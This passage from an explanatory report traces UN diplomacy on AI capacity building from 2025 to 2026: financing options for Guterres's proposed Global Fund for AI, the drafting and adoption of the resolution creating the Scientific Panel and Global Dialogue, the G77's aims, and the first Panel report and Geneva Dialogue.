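The transaction contribution's rates are so low that raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. Passengers also have to pay the airline charge when they buy a ticket, whereas technology platforms would be making a donation that they could stop at any time.

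Bonds would be more dependable, because donors to the vaccine scheme make legally binding pledges. Guterres considers them particularly suitable for data centres, which need a lot of money at the start. Bonds do suit buildings and power lines, but AI chips age quickly, and donors could still be paying for them long after a country had replaced them.

Debt swaps would bring in no new cash. They would let a government spend at home what it would otherwise have paid its creditors, which helps only if it can afford those payments. Guterres expects private investment in local companies to become viable only after a country has secured the minimum capacity, so it cannot do much for tier 0 countries.

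Guterres suggests linking some grants to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Linking grants to results reassures donors, but a government with few experts may miss its targets because it lacks the capacity that the grant is supposed to build. Guterres also includes ordinary grants, which are more predictable for such countries.

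Alongside the fund, a coordination platform would help donors avoid duplicating projects, and a matching scheme would direct training, data and computing time to countries that asked for them. Guterres suggests that companies might offer services at cost or at a discount to gain access to new markets and skilled workers. This is close to the favourable terms the G77 had wanted for technology transfer, except that the companies would expect something in return. A health ministry that received free computing time would still depend on the company's data centre.

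One example in the report comes from remote parts of Nepal, where an organisation called Possible trained health workers to use AI in diagnosis, installed open-source software for medical records and set up telehealth centres with donated equipment. Guterres describes this as building capacity through technology transfer instead of direct funding. The example shows that transfer can work on a small scale when the software is open and a donor supplies the hardware, but it does not show how to persuade the owner of a proprietary model to share it.

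### After the report

The request in paragraph 63 ended with the report. *Objective 5.9*, an entry in the UN's public tracker of Compact commitments, lists submission of the report as the only milestone and marks it completed.

The General Assembly could have taken up the idea in the WSIS review, which it concluded on 17 December 2025. The United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* repeats the Compact's sentences on AI partnerships and existing mechanisms almost word for word, but its section on AI does not mention a fund. On digital finance more broadly, states invited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to form an internal task force to study funding gaps "within existing resources" and report in 2027.

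According to GPD, the G77 wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity building and technology transfer, while the EU and others insisted on consistency with the Compact's approach. The latter view largely prevailed, and the Compact's wording, which developing countries had hoped to build on, became a reason to go no further.

States did agree on a new fellowship in AI for government officials and research programmes, which a working group of UN agencies is to set up using existing capacities. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some members considered the fellowship important, while others worried that it would duplicate existing work.

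In February 2026 Guterres was still asking for the fund. In his New Delhi speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He named no donors and announced no pledges, but he reported that states had responded to his call for a network of AI capacity-building centres, a cheaper proposal.

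Guterres argued again for wider access to AI that July, at the first meeting of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to allAfrica (2026). It is unclear whether any government had pledged money to the fund by late 2026.

### American and Chinese offers

The United States and China have both offered AI to other countries without going through a UN fund. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Federal agencies can support these packages with loans and guarantees, but they remain subject to US export controls.

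This fits the position the United States has held since at least 2013, that technology spreads best through markets. The health ministry could get a working system sooner this way than through any UN fund. But it would have to pay for the system or borrow, and a country in tier 0 may struggle to do either.

China has presented its offer as cooperation among developing countries. It led the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity building. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* lists Uganda and Zambia among the co-sponsors. Uganda was then the G77's spokesperson, and Zambia's ambassador was helping to draft the Compact. Two months after the resolution, China announced a capacity-building plan centred on training and exchanges.

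*UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries in July 2026. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, Guterres warned that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The number of signatories shows the organisation's diplomatic appeal, but not how much compute or money its members will receive, or whether they will own the equipment.

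## What did the 2025 resolution on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue give developing countries?

The General Assembly's August 2025 resolution gave developing countries a share in running two new bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and made AI capacity building one of the Dialogue's topics. It gave them no money or computing equipment, and it does not mention technology transfer.

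States had promised to create the panel and the dialogue in paragraph 56 of the Compact and, in paragraph 57, left the details to a separate negotiation. The co-facilitators' first proposal, in the zero draft reproduced by Digital Watch, was more ambitious. It called for a panel that would report every six months and give early warning of dangers, and for an annual dialogue on AI governance. Governments would have been represented at the dialogue by their AI safety institutes "or other equivalent offices", alongside experts from companies, universities and civil society. Few developing countries had such an institute in 2024, and the G77 asked on 5 April for "inclusive and equal participation by all countries".

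In Rev 1 the co-facilitators dropped the six-month interval and replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group, a yearly meeting of government experts on AI safety and governance. In Rev 2 they returned to an annual dialogue, this time among member states. The adopted text opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and has it held alongside existing UN meetings. That saves money, which suited the G77, whose position in April 2024 was that new bodies should fill a gap because they cost money.

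### The G77's plan for a panel of governments

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the resolution, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The talks began in January 2025. Iraq now spoke for the G77, and Kenya negotiated on its behalf.

The G77's proposals were larger than its earlier worries about cost would suggest. On 19 February it asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments are the members and elect a bureau, while independent experts do the scientific work. It wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries, and it wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations. On 14 March the G77 also asked for fellowships or training programmes, and for the Dialogue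 not to change location each year, since this could make it harder for developing countries to take part.

Developing countries are a majority of UN members, so a panel of governments would have given them considerable control over what the experts studied. But governments in the IPCC also approve its summaries line by line. Doing the same for AI would have been slow and would have let every government, including those of the United States and China, try to soften findings it disliked.

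The G77 did not ask for technology transfer in its statements of January, February and March 2025, or in the one it made when the Assembly adopted the resolution. It may have done so in the written proposals it sent to the co-facilitators. In public, it had moved from the dispute over qualifiers to capacity building and the design of the two bodies.

### Six months of drafts

The co-facilitators published their first draft on 19 March. As reproduced in clause-by-clause comments by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organization (ICC, 2025), the draft would have divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to lead the work. The General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats shared equally among the UN's five regional groups. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would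 therefore have had 24 of the 40 seats, but on the less powerful committee.

By 15 May this had become a single panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. States would nominate and elect ten of the committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. The G77 had "strongly" rejected an earlier proposal for a selection committee. In the next draft, which the UN (2025) published on 4 June, the co-facilitators removed the committee and had the Secretary-General recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint.

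The early June draft was also much shorter, and it reduced capacity building to two words in a list of topics, "capacity gaps". Three weeks later, the co-facilitators restored a good deal of what had been cut in their draft of 24 June (UN, 2025).

| Draft (2025) | Choice of Panel members | Capacity building | Text for states to agree after the Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | "Due consideration" to states' nominations | "Capacity gaps" | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
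| 24 June | The same; at most two members per nationality | Adds high-performance computing, open models and a separate paragraph | A resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | No reference to states' nominations; at most two per affiliation | The same topics; softer wording in the separate paragraph | A negotiated declaration |
| Adopted, 26 August | "Due consideration" to states' nominations; at most two per nationality or affiliation | As on 17 July | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |

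On 17 July, the co-facilitators sent a letter putting the July draft under silence procedure until 1 pm the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). At least one state almost certainly objected, because the Assembly did not adopt a resolution until five weeks later, and the text had changed by then.

The adopted text restored states' nominations, which were missing from the July draft from the UN (2025). This was a gain for the G77, which had listed a meaningful part in nominations among its priorities. But the adopted text also dropped the draft's declaration, a loss for the group because it had wanted a clear outcome from the Dialogue. That change brought the Dialogue closer to what ICC had recommended, an exchange of experience in which delegates would not be "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". It is unclear which governments asked for either change.

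### What the resolution provides

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets up a Panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates based on expertise, geographical and gender balance, and representation of countries at "varying levels of technological development". Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot serve.

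One of the Panel's two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The resolution does not reserve seats for any region, whereas the March draft would have reserved regional seats on the Advisory Committee. But the limit of two members per nationality helps spread seats among more countries, because the United States and China can hold at most four between them.

Each year the Panel issues a summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add briefs on particular themes. Under this rule, it can report that a few countries own most of the world's compute but can't tell them to share it.

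The Panel also has to work from existing research. In the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), published in February, the co-facilitators had envisaged that the Panel would "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps". The G77 wanted something similar, but ICC wanted the Panel only to collect and condense existing knowledge. The Assembly sided with ICC. That keeps the Panel cheap and quick, but its reports will probably neglect countries that researchers have neglected.

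The Dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It too has one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safety, human rights, human oversight and open-source software. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

Under "capacity gaps", participants are to discuss how existing programmes could help developing countries to use AI and to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills". This is the resolution's only reference to compute, and the wording comes almost entirely from paragraph 61 of the Compact. It was part of a promise there, but the resolution uses it only to describe a topic for discussion and so adds no commitment.

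In a separate paragraph on capacity building, the Assembly encourages UN agencies to take account of the two bodies' work and to offer "tailored assistance" within their existing mandates and resources. On 24 June the co-facilitators proposed that the Assembly decide that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to capacity building, but in the adopted version the Assembly only "stresses" that they will.

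The resolution requires the UN to provide a secretariat from existing resources. For anything more, including travel support for participants from developing countries, the Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to make "voluntary contributions". A ministry that cannot afford to send an official to Geneva therefore depends on finding a donor. The G77 had opposed the word "voluntary" in the Compact's language on technology transfer, and the resolution uses it only once, in the paragraph on donations. The G77 did not get fellowships, but it did secure publication of the contributions, which will let delegates see whether a company with an interest in the discussion has helped to pay for it.

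### The American vote against the Panel

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have asked for a vote but did not. The G77 joined the consensus, but said that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued" as a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity building.

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 people whom Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The UN (2026) recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying that he managed a leading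 state-owned bank.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied that AI creates interdependence that requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Mexico and the G77 regretted that there had been a vote.

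The American complaint about regulation does not fit the resolution well, because the Panel cannot prescribe policy and the Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs. The complaint is more plausible as a worry about later negotiations. In 2027 governments are to agree on "common understandings" about AI governance, and other delegations could then cite these, as they do with agreed language on technology transfer. But a government with that worry can influence the wording by taking part in the consultations.

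The states that supported the Panel wanted different things from it. The European Union, joined by Australia, Canada, South Korea and others, stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom asked the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements. China urged them to make capacity building a "core issue". Uruguay, now speaking for the G77, said that cooperation must prioritise capacity building, "affordable and sustainable financing" and technology transfer. The G77 had made a similar request on 13 January, at the first consultations on the Dialogue, calling for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". The group was raising the subject again after a year in which its main statements on the two bodies had omitted it, but the resolution was already settled.

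### The Panel's first report

The Panel chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs. They presented a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed them.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries combined about 10%. The Panel also found that the AI divide depends on countries' access to AI and on their capacity to influence how it develops, which includes infrastructure, talent and the ability to govern AI.

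This supports the G77's case. A country that only has access to other countries' systems is still on the wrong side of the divide the Panel describes, and training courses alone will not provide infrastructure. However, Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Developing countries can cite the figures when they ask for technology or money, but they cannot say that the Panel supports the request.

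According to a transcript published by the UN, one speaker at the Dialogue concluded from the figures that "[c]oncentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." Countries and companies with the most compute have more influence over which risks researchers measure and which languages they test. This could also affect the Panel, because it relies on research that others have chosen to do.

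### The Geneva Dialogue

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN promised in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that "every country has a seat at the table", but some 20 to 30 of its 193 members were absent, depending on the count. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

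The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs accommodated both priorities. One of the four themes, "bridging AI divides", combined the resolution's topics of capacity gaps and open models.

Guterres spoke about finance and compute at the opening but did not mention technology transfer. According to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, he said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He said he would soon send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and "affordable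 computing power".

He also reported that more than 20 member states had nominated centres for the AI capacity-building network he had called for. Later that month in Shanghai, he confirmed that China was among the contributors, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The network may help with training and exchanging experience, but a centre can join without supplying servers or licensing a model.

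South Centre went further in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). It called for the Global Fund and listed knowledge sharing and technology transfer among its priorities. It also wanted governments to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries could control how others collect their data and get a share of the benefits. This would give them something to bargain with, which the Compact's language on technology transfer does not.

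The United States took part despite its vote in February, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. For the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In Tanner and colleagues' account, neither speech focused on what richer countries might provide to poorer ones.

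In their summary, which the UN published, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The second concerns persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and infrastructure. The co-chairs listed what they consider essential to closing these divides, including sustained investment, capacity building, knowledge sharing and "access to relevant technologies and resources". They did not mention technology transfer or a fund in any of the four areas.

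"Access" is easier to accept than "transfer" because a health ministry can have access and still be only a customer. The co-chairs seem to have seen this problem, since they also wrote that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", but they did not say who should supply the equipment or the know-how.

No government had to accept the summary's wording, so it carries less weight than a resolution passed by consensus. But the co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must take it into account when they consult governments on the "common understandings". Those will feed into the review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. States may also decide during that session whether the two bodies continue. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution schedules no Dialogue after New York.
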